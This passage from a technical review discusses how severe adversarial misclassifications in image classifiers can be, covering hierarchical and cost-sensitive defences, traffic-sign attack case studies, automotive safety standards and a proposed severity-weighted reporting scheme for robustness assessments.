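The severity of an error depends on whether the root or the leaf classifier has the weaker guarantee. With a root guarantee of 0.8 and a leaf guarantee of 0.3, an attacker may be able to get a husky labeled a malamute with a perturbation of 0.3, but needs at least 0.8 to get it labeled a fire engine. If the root's guarantee is 0.2 and the leaf's is 0.6, the smallest perturbation that causes an error may cause a severe one, because once the root sends the husky to the vehicle classifier, every possible answer is a vehicle.

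Splitting the task can still help, because each component has fewer labels to choose from. If the highest-scoring wrong label belongs to another group, the leaf classifier cannot output it, and the margin widens. Chandrasekaran and colleagues computed certificates for subsets of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that the average certified radius grew as the subsets shrank.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then built two small hierarchies, each with one root and two leaf classifiers. They attacked the root first, then attacked the leaves on images the root still classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, split into living and non-living things, accuracy under attack was 45.5%, compared with 38.8% for a single network. On handwritten digits, the hierarchy was less accurate than the single network, at 84.7% compared with 87.1%. The digit groups came from clustering a network's internal features, and the researchers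 suggest that this grouping may not be the best for robustness. In a separate attack on the CIFAR-10 root alone, the root still chose the right group for 84.3% of images and sent the rest, about one in six, to the wrong half of the hierarchy.

Another way to protect the root is to give it a different sensor. For road signs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a root that identifies the sign's shape from laser range measurements (LiDAR) instead of camera pixels. Stickers can make a camera-based network classify a stop sign as a speed limit, but they don't change the stop sign's octagonal shape. This protection works only if the attacker can't also tamper with the LiDAR data.

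### From kingdoms to species

Jeanneret and colleagues kept a single network and changed the order in which it learns. Their curriculum for hierarchical adversarial training (CHAT) works down the biological tree of iNaturalist-H:

1. Train the network adversarially to recognise only the broadest groups, such as the three kingdoms.
2. Replace its last layer with a larger one for the next level, and copy each group's weights to all the groups directly beneath it.
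3. Train the whole network adversarially on the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels are species.

Right after the last copying, all the species in a genus have the same score, so the network can't tell them apart, but it keeps what it learned about separating genera. The last switch comes 35% of the way through training, leaving the other 65% for the 1,010 species. When each level got equal time, accuracy on clean images was nearly eight percentage points lower.

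Under 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, the curriculum raised accuracy from 11.07% to 12.15%. Among misclassified images, it lowered the average distance between the correct and predicted species from 3.25 to 3.01. The number of mistakes fell too, so this average did not fall merely because extra mild mistakes diluted it. Over all images, including those classified correctly, the average distance fell by about 9%, from 2.89 to 2.64.

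Most of this improvement has little to do with attacks. On clean images, the curriculum raised accuracy from 29.6% to 34.1% and lowered the mean distance over all images from 2.29 to 1.96. The attack added 0.68 to the curriculum network's mean distance and 0.60 to the ordinary network's. The curriculum seems to have produced a better classifier without reducing how much it loses under attack. When Jeanneret and colleagues tuned both kinds of training separately, the gap under PGD narrowed. Accuracy was 12.3% with ordinary training and 13.4% with the curriculum, the average mistakes were 3.20 and 3.06, and the attack added about 0.6 to each network's mean distance.

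The advantage remained under attacks designed to cause severe errors. Under the version of AutoAttack that targets groups in the tree, the tuned curriculum network had an accuracy of 17.8%, compared with 16.7% without the curriculum, and the mean distance of its mistakes was 4.21 instead of 4.32. The mean distance over all images, including those classified correctly, was therefore about 4% lower with the curriculum.

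### Practising on similar labels

Abreu and colleagues tried to make a classifier's mistakes less severe, though not necessarily less frequent. During training on CIFAR-100, they adversarially perturbed each image to push the classifier towards one of the five labels closest to the correct one in WordNet.

The simplest version, which kept the original label for the attacked image, did not make mistakes milder. This is perhaps because teaching a network to label a husky image "husky" after it has been altered towards "malamute" teaches it to separate the two classes, while the method is supposed to favour confusion between similar classes. Splitting the label equally between the original and target classes helped slightly. The best version used split labels and a large $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5 for 200 passes, followed by 100 passes of ordinary training on clean images.

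On clean photographs, a standard network made the mildest mistakes. The staged network did best under untargeted attacks with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1.5 to 2.0. Perturbations of that size can be visible. In one example, the attack added a recognisable wheel to a ship, and the network classified the ship as an automobile. The staged network made milder mistakes than the standard one on 15 of 19 kinds of severe image corruption, such as blur, but the standard network more often did best on mild corruption.

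Both of Abreu and colleagues' measures cover only wrong answers, so they are open to the averaging trap. The trap probably doesn't distort the comparison much under strong attacks, because a network that finished with ordinary training is likely to misclassify nearly every image at those budgets, as a standard network does.

It matters more for their finding that ordinary adversarial training made the average mistake considerably worse. Ma and colleagues' $\ell_2$ results show the same pattern, and also why it can mislead. With a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained network kept a smaller share of its errors in the correct superclass than the standard network did. But it made fewer errors overall, so it put only 46% of all images in a wrong superclass, compared with 68% for the standard network.

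Non-robust features are patterns that help a network predict but mean nothing to people. Abreu and colleagues suggest that their method works by aligning these features across similar classes. Their evidence is that the method succeeded only after the final stage of ordinary training let the network use such features again.

### Training against a cost matrix

A cost matrix, unlike a tree, can penalise mistaking class A for class B more than the reverse, and it can be used directly in the training loss. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* combines such a matrix with a certified bound. For an image with correct label $y$ and each costly wrong label $k$, it computes $J_k$, a lower bound on the lead $z_y - z_k$ over every perturbation within the budget. If $J_k$ is positive, no attack within the budget can make the classifier predict $k$.

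Finding the true minimum lead is too slow, so the method uses a convex relaxation. It replaces the bent response curve of each artificial neuron with a slightly larger region bounded by straight lines. The network's possible outputs then form a set that is too large but easy to search, so the bound is safe though often pessimistic. Training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{penalty} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{k} C(y,k)\, e^{-J_k}\right)$$

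For a poisonous mushroom with a guaranteed lead of 2 over "edible", a cost of 1,000 gives a penalty of about 4.9, while a cost of 1 gives 0.13. A cost of 0 gives no penalty, however easy the error is to cause.

The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images for which the certificate could not rule out the severe error at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Each row describes a separately trained network.

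| Costly error | Robust training with equal costs | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| Frog called a bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Cat called an airplane | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Dog called anything else | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| Any animal called a vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Any vehicle called an animal | 12.1% | 8.0% |

Clean accuracy rose in every case, from 68.2% to between 69.3% and 73.4%. The network with equal costs is trained to resist errors between all 90 ordered pairs of labels, which takes up much of its capacity. Cost-sensitive training can leave out most of these errors, which probably makes them easier for an attacker to cause. The perturbation budget is only a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the method is limited to small networks.

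*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* extends the idea to larger networks. An ordinary smoothing certificate compares the top label's share of the noisy copies, $p_A$, with the share of the strongest rival. The new one considers only the rivals in $\Omega_y$, the set of labels that carry a cost when $y$ is correct:

$$R_{\text{cost}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}\left(\max_{k \in \Omega_y} p_k\right)\right]$$

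Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and a husky photograph has shares of 60% for husky, 30% for malamute and 4% for fire engine, with the rest spread thinly over other labels. The ordinary radius is 0.19, because malamute is close behind. If the certificate only has to rule out vehicle labels, the radius is 0.50 for the same network. Malamute might overtake husky within that distance, but fire engine can't, so the prediction can't become fire engine. Unlike affinity robustness, this certificate can allow an error in one direction and rule out the reverse.

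The cost-sensitive radius is never smaller than the ordinary one, and the two are equal if every wrong label has a cost. However, the cost-sensitive radius is zero for any image that the classifier mislabels without an attack. This includes a husky mislabeled as a malamute, even if no attack could make the classifier label it a fire engine.

The matching training method estimates these radii and tries to enlarge those that are positive but below a chosen threshold, giving more weight to more severe errors. This part of the loss excludes images that are already safe or that the network gets wrong. One CIFAR-10 test treated all errors on a single chosen class as equally severe. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the method certified 54.8% of that class, compared with 27.3% for the best training method that ignored severity, and overall accuracy did not fall. But giving the chosen class more weight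 in an existing method achieved 53.5%, so the new loss added little. It added more when only one specific error mattered, raising the certified share from 80.4% to 92.4%.

These gains are still far from practical safety, as a test on photographs of skin lesions shows. Calling a malignant lesion benign counted as ten times as bad as the reverse. The method certified 34.4% of the cost-sensitive images, against 21.7% for the best alternative. But even without an attack, it recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions. Its overall accuracy was 83.2% because most of the lesions were benign.

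A simpler use of costs is to protect whole classes. In *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022) add a cost matrix to ordinary adversarial training, using high-value banknotes as an example of a class to protect. They report much better accuracy under attack for the protected classes and accept that accuracy on other classes may fall. Because their goal is accuracy on the protected class, mistaking a $100 note for a $50 note counts as much as mistaking it for a $1 note.

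### Several levels at once in CLIP

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet using superclasses as well as specific labels. For a wolf, the text encoder receives a prompt for each level, such as wolf, canine, mammal and animal. No image shows a general mammal, so the method averages the embeddings of images that belong to the same group. The model is then trained to resist a single perturbation that attacks the classification at all levels at once, with more weight on the specific ones.

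The embeddings lie in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the room grows rapidly towards the edge, much as the number of labels grows with each level down a tree. Broad groups go near the centre and specific labels near the edge.

Under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, average accuracy over 15 datasets was 44.34%. The best rival, the 2025 method AoS, reached 43.88%, while the older FARE reached 37.93% and CLIP without a defence reached 7.21%. The average lead over AoS was under half a percentage point, but AoS was behind on 13 of the 15 datasets. Training on five different trees increased the average to 45.39%.

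These figures measure accuracy on specific labels, so they don't show whether the remaining errors became milder. Accuracy on superclasses is a closer measure of that. Under AutoAttack, adding superclasses to the training without the curved space raised superclass accuracy from 47.2% to 55.4%, and the curved space added another 1.8 points. For specific labels, the curved space helped more than the superclasses, adding 4.6 points compared with 0.5 for superclasses alone. When Dong and colleagues assigned 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels to random superclasses, accuracy on ImageNet under PGD fell only from 47.8% to 46.4%, so the method does not need a very accurate tree.

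### Gains under attacks that know the hierarchy

A defence can look good under ordinary PGD and fail against an attacker who aims for severe errors. Ma and colleagues found a striking case when they tried a simpler alternative to HAR, a single network with an extra term in its loss:

$$L = -\log p_y - \log \sum_{i \in S(y)} p_i$$

The second term penalises probability assigned outside the correct superclass $S(y)$. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with this loss increased the share of images classified in the right superclass under untargeted PGD from 84.1% to 87.4%. The training also helped when the attack used the new loss. Under the search for labels outside the superclass, however, the share fell to 22.3%, compared with 77.4% for the network trained without the extra term. The attack used in training had evidently missed most of the severe errors possible within the budget.

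Abreu and colleagues tested their staged training only on untargeted attacks and natural corruption, so their method could have the same weakness. Dong and colleagues' main comparison with AoS and FARE also uses ordinary PGD on specific labels. The other main results come from tests aimed at severe or costly errors, or from certificates, which cover every attack within the budget. The next table puts those results on a common scale. For HAR and CLIP, a severe error is a wrong superclass. For the curriculum, the table reports the mean distance over all images, and for the cost-sensitive methods, the share of images without a certificate.

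| Method | Test | Change in severe errors | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, CIFAR-10 | search outside the superclass | −27% | −4.5 |
| HAR, CIFAR-100 | search outside the superclass | −0.5% | −10.1 |
| Curriculum, iNaturalist-H | AutoAttack aimed at groups | −4% | +1.4 |
| Convex relaxation, animals called vehicles | certificate | −55% | +5.2 |
| Cost-sensitive smoothing, one CIFAR-10 class | certificate | −38% | +1.6 |
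| CLIP trained on several levels, compared with TeCoA | AutoAttack on superclass prompts | −19% | +9.5 |

The budgets and datasets differ too much to rank the methods, but the largest reductions come from those that defend against a short list of errors. The convex relaxation method shows the same pattern within a single dataset of handwritten digits. It cut the share of uncertified images by 66% to 90% when it defended only against one digit being mistaken for one other, and by about 30% when it defended against half of all such errors.

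## How each outcome should count in a safety assessment

Researchers disagree about whether an attack that makes a classifier label a husky as a malamute has succeeded. Ozbulak and colleagues doubt that it has when the classifier already ranked the new label highly before the attack. They argue that whether such an error should count depends on the context, and they call for studies of specific threats.

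The opposing view is based on what an attacker can do. NIST describes an evasion attack as one that can change an image's label to any class the attacker chooses. On this view, the label produced in one experiment matters little, because the next attacker may want a different one. A mild change of label still proves that the classifier offers no guarantee for that image.

The two sides are answering different questions. Ozbulak and colleagues are concerned with the harm that attacks would do in use, which is an average over the attacks people actually carry out:

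$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{a} P(a)\; C(y, f(x_a))$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability of attack $a$, $x_a$ is the image it produces, and $C$ is the cost matrix. The other side wants to know whether a claim about the classifier is true, such as "no perturbation within the budget changes this label". One counterexample refutes that claim, whether the new label is "malamute" or "fire engine". A change to "malamute" may add almost nothing to the expected harm, and it doesn't show whether the attacker could have reached "fire engine".

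Estimating harm requires knowing how real attackers work, since they may use different methods from researchers. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passes doubtful images to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these images, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. An estimate based on PGD would have described attacks that nobody there was using. But a guarantee has to hold against the strongest attack available, because attackers can change their methods once a system is in use.

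The attacker's degree of control matters too. Ozbulak and colleagues note that when an attacker builds images on one network to fool another, a chosen label transfers far less often than an error of any kind. Such an attacker can make the classifier err but can seldom choose which label it gives, which is some reason to weight errors by what usually happens. An attacker with access to the network's parameters has much more choice, since targeted PGD on undefended networks almost always reaches the chosen label, even an unrelated one.

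### Where distance and harm diverge

Estimating expected harm requires a severity value for each error. Distance in a class hierarchy can be a misleading substitute for that value, as traffic signs show.

In 2020, researchers at the security firm McAfee made stickers that caused a webcam-based classifier to read a stop sign as "Added Lane", according to Autocar Pro. Cars at the time didn't brake for stop signs by themselves, so the error did no harm, and the team switched to speed limits. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* reports that black tape across the first digit of a 35 mph sign made the camera system in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph, and the cruise control accelerated. Most hierarchies of signs would put two speed limits side by side and a stop sign in another group, so they would rank the stop sign error as worse, even though the speed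 limit error was more dangerous for those cars.

The larger misreading may also have been easier to catch. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) notes that 85 mph limits are uncommon. A check against a map would probably have rejected that reading but might have accepted a false limit of 45 mph.

Harm also depends on which class is mistaken for which. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tests an attack that uses light to mark a sign with stripes visible to a camera but not to people. The study reports success rates for specific target labels, both with and without knowledge of the classifier's internals.

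| Change of speed limit | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 km/h | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| 30 to 60 km/h | 84.0% | 25.9% |
| 30 to 80 km/h | 100% | 99.9% |
| 80 to 30 km/h | 99.9% | 100% |

A hierarchy assigns the same distance to misreading a 30 speed-limit sign as 80 and misreading an 80 sign as 30. The first error could make a car speed past a school, and the second could make it brake suddenly in fast traffic. The attack also made the classifier output 80 more reliably than 60, so the more dangerous error was easier to cause.

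Some distant errors are dangerous because of the action they trigger. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tested black and white stickers designed to work on many signs, and the classifier most often mistook the altered signs for a pedestrian crossing. The researchers describe a car that stops for a crossing while merging onto a highway and causes a crash. They tested only a classifier, though, and a car that knew it was on a highway could treat a pedestrian crossing there as suspicious. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) simulated an infrared display on a German 30 km/h sign, and the wrong labels included "speed limit 80" and "priority road". The researchers single out confusion with other speed limits as potentially safety-critical.

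In medical imaging, *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* treats calling a malignant tumour benign as much worse for the patient than the reverse. Whether a class hierarchy separates malignant from benign tumours depends on how it is organised. Melanomas and ordinary moles both arise from pigment cells, so a tree organised by cell type would put them together, while a tree that first divides malignant from benign would put them far apart.

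In *H2EDL*, Liu and Zhuang (2026) trained classifiers on hierarchies of aircraft and skin lesions. When their method got the specific label wrong, it still chose the correct broad category 19% more often than a baseline. The tests included no attacker. The improvement protects a patient only if the broad categories separate dangerous lesions from harmless ones.

A near confusion can also do more damage because people don't notice it. Paniagua and colleagues imagine a city that adjusts its traffic lights to the types of vehicle waiting. An attacker who makes the classifier label cars as commercial vehicles could disrupt traffic for some time, but operators would probably notice a sudden stream of emergency vehicles. They also suggest that nonsensical labels may help software detect attacks.

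### From a wrong label to harm

A wrong label does harm through the action that follows it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a study of failures in autonomous vehicles, therefore calls a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planning software's safety decision. For example, a false alarm in a neighbouring lane may not affect the car. By this test, a wrong label is harmless if it leads to the same action as the correct one.

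Checks and fallbacks also affect the cost. Suppose that label $k$ leads to action $a(k)$, that this action does harm $H(y, a(k))$ when the correct label is $y$, and that a check rejects the label with probability $q$. If the system then takes a fallback action $a_0$, the cost of the error is

$$C(y,k) = (1-q)\,H(y, a(k)) + q\,H(y, a_0)$$

In an invented example, a car on a motorway misreads a speed limit sign as a pedestrian crossing sign. Acting on that label would do 100 units of harm, but a map check rejects it 95% of the time, and the fallback does 1 unit. The expected harm is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95 units. A second car reads a limit of 30 as 50, which would do only 20 units of harm, but the check catches this error only 10% of the time. The expected harm is 0.90 × 20 + 0.10 × 1 = 18.1 units, about three times as high.

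If the attacker can defeat the check, $q$ is zero and the order reverses again, with the two outcomes counting as 100 and 20. The value of $q$ should therefore come from tests in which the attacker knows about the check and tries to get past it. Any credit given for a second sensor should come from the same kind of test.

The system's memory can also change the outcome. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. If a hiding attack works on 90% of individual frames, it works on 20 independent frames in a row only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of the time. Memory may help an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear. If one detection is enough and the attack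 works on 10% of frames, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent frames is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Real frames resemble one another, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Class hierarchies also don't cover objects that the system fails to detect, such as a missed pedestrian, because there is no wrong label whose distance from the correct one could be measured. Lanus and colleagues suggest that such failures may reasonably count as worse than any misclassification, and they leave room for them at the bottom of their scoring scale.

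### Severity in safety standards

Safety engineers have long graded failures by their consequences. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, has four severity classes, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for fatal ones. Assessors combine severity with exposure (how often the relevant driving situation arises) and controllability (how well a driver could prevent the harm). MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard, uses the levels catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible.

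Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted those four levels to AI systems that process business documents. A catastrophic failure stops automated processing, and a critical one requires human review before anyone relies on the result. People check marginal failures by sampling, and software handles negligible ones. Boston and colleagues warn that a system with 87% average accuracy can still fail unpredictably on the rare cases with the most at stake. Their work doesn't concern attacks on images, but linking each level to a response would be useful there too, because a developer who calls an error negligible would have to accept that nobody will review it.

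Exposure is harder to apply to attacks because an attacker can wait for a dangerous situation that may be rare in ordinary driving, or choose a road where it occurs. ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for vehicles, instead combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied both approaches to the cameras and networks of automated vehicles. One threat they assessed is a sticker that makes a network mistake a vehicle for empty road. They rated its impact high, its feasibility medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and its overall risk high. They rated the risk of an attack that inserts an object inconsistent with the scene as medium, partly because monitoring could detect it. This fits the argument that absurd errors can be easier to contain.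 But they acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement, and they rated adversarial misclassification as a single hazard without distinguishing between wrong labels.

| Document | What it grades or covers | Relevance to adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | vehicle hazards, by severity, exposure and controllability | doesn't mention neural networks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | attacks on vehicles, by impact and feasibility | applies to attacks on perception |
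| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety in road vehicles | covers lack of robustness |
| UL 4600 | safety of autonomous vehicles | names adversarial weaknesses |
| MIL-STD-882E | system failures, on four levels | general, but adaptable |
| NIST's taxonomy | types of attack on AI | covers them without a severity scale |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), comes closest to what an assessor of classifiers needs. It has a clause on classifying errors by their safety impact and another on metrics and thresholds, but it addresses unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI component, which hasn't happened for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. A manufacturer still has to work out which wrong labels lead to which hazards,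 and how often it can tolerate them. NIST defines risk partly by the severity of the outcome but doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application.

### A reporting scheme

An assessment can address both sides of the dispute by reporting the loss of the guarantee and the harm separately. The scheme below uses four kinds of figure: robust accuracy, the share of images an attacker can push to each severity level or higher, a score for worst-case harm, and a ranking measure for systems that use more than the top label.

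Let $s(y,k)$ be the severity level of predicting $k$ when $y$ is correct. Level 0 is a correct label and level 1 is a wrong label that does negligible harm. The share of images that an attacker can push to level $\ell$ or beyond is

$$R_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} s\left(y_i, f(x_i+\delta)\right) \geq \ell\right]$$

Robust accuracy is then $1 - R_1$. The higher levels depend on harm, so a near confusion may score worse than a distant error.

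For a worked example, suppose a car sets its speed from a classifier tested on 100 signs, 20 each for limits of 30, 50, 60, 70 and 80 km/h. The operator has chosen these levels and costs:

| Level | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | correct limit | 0 |
| 1 | wrong by 10 km/h | 0 |
| 2 | too low by more than 10 km/h | 10 |
| 3 | too high by more than 10 km/h | 100 |

If $c_\ell$ is the cost of level $\ell$ and costs never fall as the level rises, the average worst-case cost follows directly from the shares:

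$$\text{worst-case cost} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{3}(c_\ell - c_{\ell-1})\,R_\ell = 10R_2 + 90R_3$$

An image that reaches level 3 is in both shares, so it contributes 10 + 90 = 100, as it should.

1. Fix the levels and costs before looking at any results.
2. Run a strong standard attack, such as AutoAttack, to estimate robust accuracy.
3. For each image, aim separate attacks at the labels that would reach level 3. If they all fail, try the labels that would reach level 2.
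4. Keep the worst label that any attack produced, including attacks that missed their target. Include the label of the unaltered image too.
5. Report the shares for all images and for each correct label separately.

Only the harmful labels need their own attacks, which can save a lot of time compared with a search over every wrong label.

The table gives invented results for three models, along with a program that answers "30" to every sign.

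| Model | Robust accuracy | Level 2 or worse | Level 3 | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 60% | 30% | 20% | 21.0 |
| Model E | 50% | 20% | 5% | 6.5 |
| Model F | 55% | 10% | 8% | 8.2 |
| Always "30" | 20% | 80% | 0% | 8.0 |

Model D would rank above Model E on a leaderboard because it keeps the correct label more often. But an attacker could make Model D output a dangerously high speed limit for four times as many signs as Model E, and its worst-case severity is more than three times as high. Someone studying defences in general might still care more about how often the label stays correct.

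Changes below the top label have no effect on this car, so the report can leave out the ranking measure. A report on a skin classifier that shows a doctor three suggestions should include it. Suppose an attacker can push "melanoma" out of first place in 60 of 100 photographs of melanomas, and out of the top three in 25 of those. In the other 35, the doctor still sees "melanoma" among the suggestions, so the report could give those photographs a lower severity level. For a tracker that averages several frames, the tester should attack the frames together and score the label produced by the average.

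### Who sets the costs

If level 1 errors are given zero weight, Model E has a lower (better) worst-case score than Model D for any weights at levels 2 and 3 that rise with severity, because its shares at both levels are lower. If level 1 errors also counted, Model D could score better, because an attacker can change fewer of its labels. The choice between Models E and F depends on the weights. Model F is better if a level 3 error is less than about 4.3 times as bad as a level 2 error, and otherwise Model E is. At weights of 10 and 30, for instance, Model F scores 2.6 and Model E scores 3.0. Publishing the break-even ratio lets readers apply their own judgement.

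People may also dispute the levels. The operator treats a car that drives too slowly as a lesser problem, but sudden braking in fast traffic may belong at level 3. A person who lives beside a school may not accept that 10 km/h over the limit is harmless. The operator knows how the system acts on each label, but pedestrians bear some of the harm and have less say in setting the levels. A regulator or an independent assessor could set them for a whole type of system, which would also make results from different manufacturers comparable.

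A developer could easily game the scheme by choosing the levels after the test. If level 3 began at more than 20 km/h over the limit, reading 30 as 50 would count as harmless, and the level 3 share might fall without any change to the classifier. The developer could also choose favorable test images. If the five images behind Model E's 5% level 3 share are all 30 km/h signs, an attacker can make the car speed past a quarter of such signs. Adding more 80 km/h signs, for which no listed limit is too high, would lower the overall share further. Reporting the level 3 share separately for each correct label exposes this.

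The program that always answers "30" has a lower worst-case cost than Models D and F. It ignores the picture, so no attack can change its answer, and it never causes speeding. But it would make the car drive too slowly past four-fifths of the signs. Its robust accuracy of 20% reveals this problem, which is a good reason never to publish the cost alone. The report should also include accuracy and cost on clean images, because most images a system receives probably won't have been altered by an attacker.

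### How attack strength limits the figures

The share of images that an attack pushes to a given severity level is a lower bound, since a stronger attack might push more images to that level. The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. For example, Ma and colleagues' extra loss term improved results under ordinary PGD but made them much worse under a search for labels outside the superclass. A developer who ran only PGD, the weaker attack, would have reported an improvement. NIST therefore recommends testing with strong attacks adapted to the defence.

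Attacks give a lower bound on the share of images open to level 3 errors, and certificates give an upper bound if they cover the same classifier and budget. Suppose certificates rule out level 3 errors for 60 of Model D's 100 images and 70 of Model E's. The true level 3 share is then between 20% and 40% for Model D and between 5% and 30% for Model E. These ranges overlap, so Model E's advantage at level 3 is likely but unproven.

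*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* turns certificates into a cost. If $S$ is the set of test images for which at least one error has a cost, and $r_j(x)$ is the radius within which no attack can produce label $j$, the certified robust cost is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\sum_{j:\,C(y,j)>0} C(y,j)\,\mathbf{1}\left[r_j(x)\leq\epsilon\right]$$

Adding the severity scores of all the harmful labels that a certificate can't rule out gives a loose upper bound, because an attacker can produce only one label at a time. Suppose misclassifying a 30 km/h sign as 50, 60, 70 or 80 has a score of 100 in each case. If the certificate rules out none of these labels, the sign adds 400 to the total. Taking only the largest score for each image gives a tighter bound of 100.

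Neither bound covers an attacker who goes outside the tested budget. McAfee's tape changed a small part of a sign by a large amount, which an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 doesn't allow. An assessment of a car therefore needs to test tape, stickers and light as well as small pixel changes.

Results on digital images may not hold on the road. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), researchers printed altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them to imitate a drive. The attacks' success varied between classifiers, and visible alterations worked better than inconspicuous ones. The researchers thought some alterations might have done poorly in the drive-through test because they were nearly invisible, but that this couldn't explain the gap between the digital and physical tests. A severity share measured on digital images may therefore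 be too high for one physical attack and too low for another.
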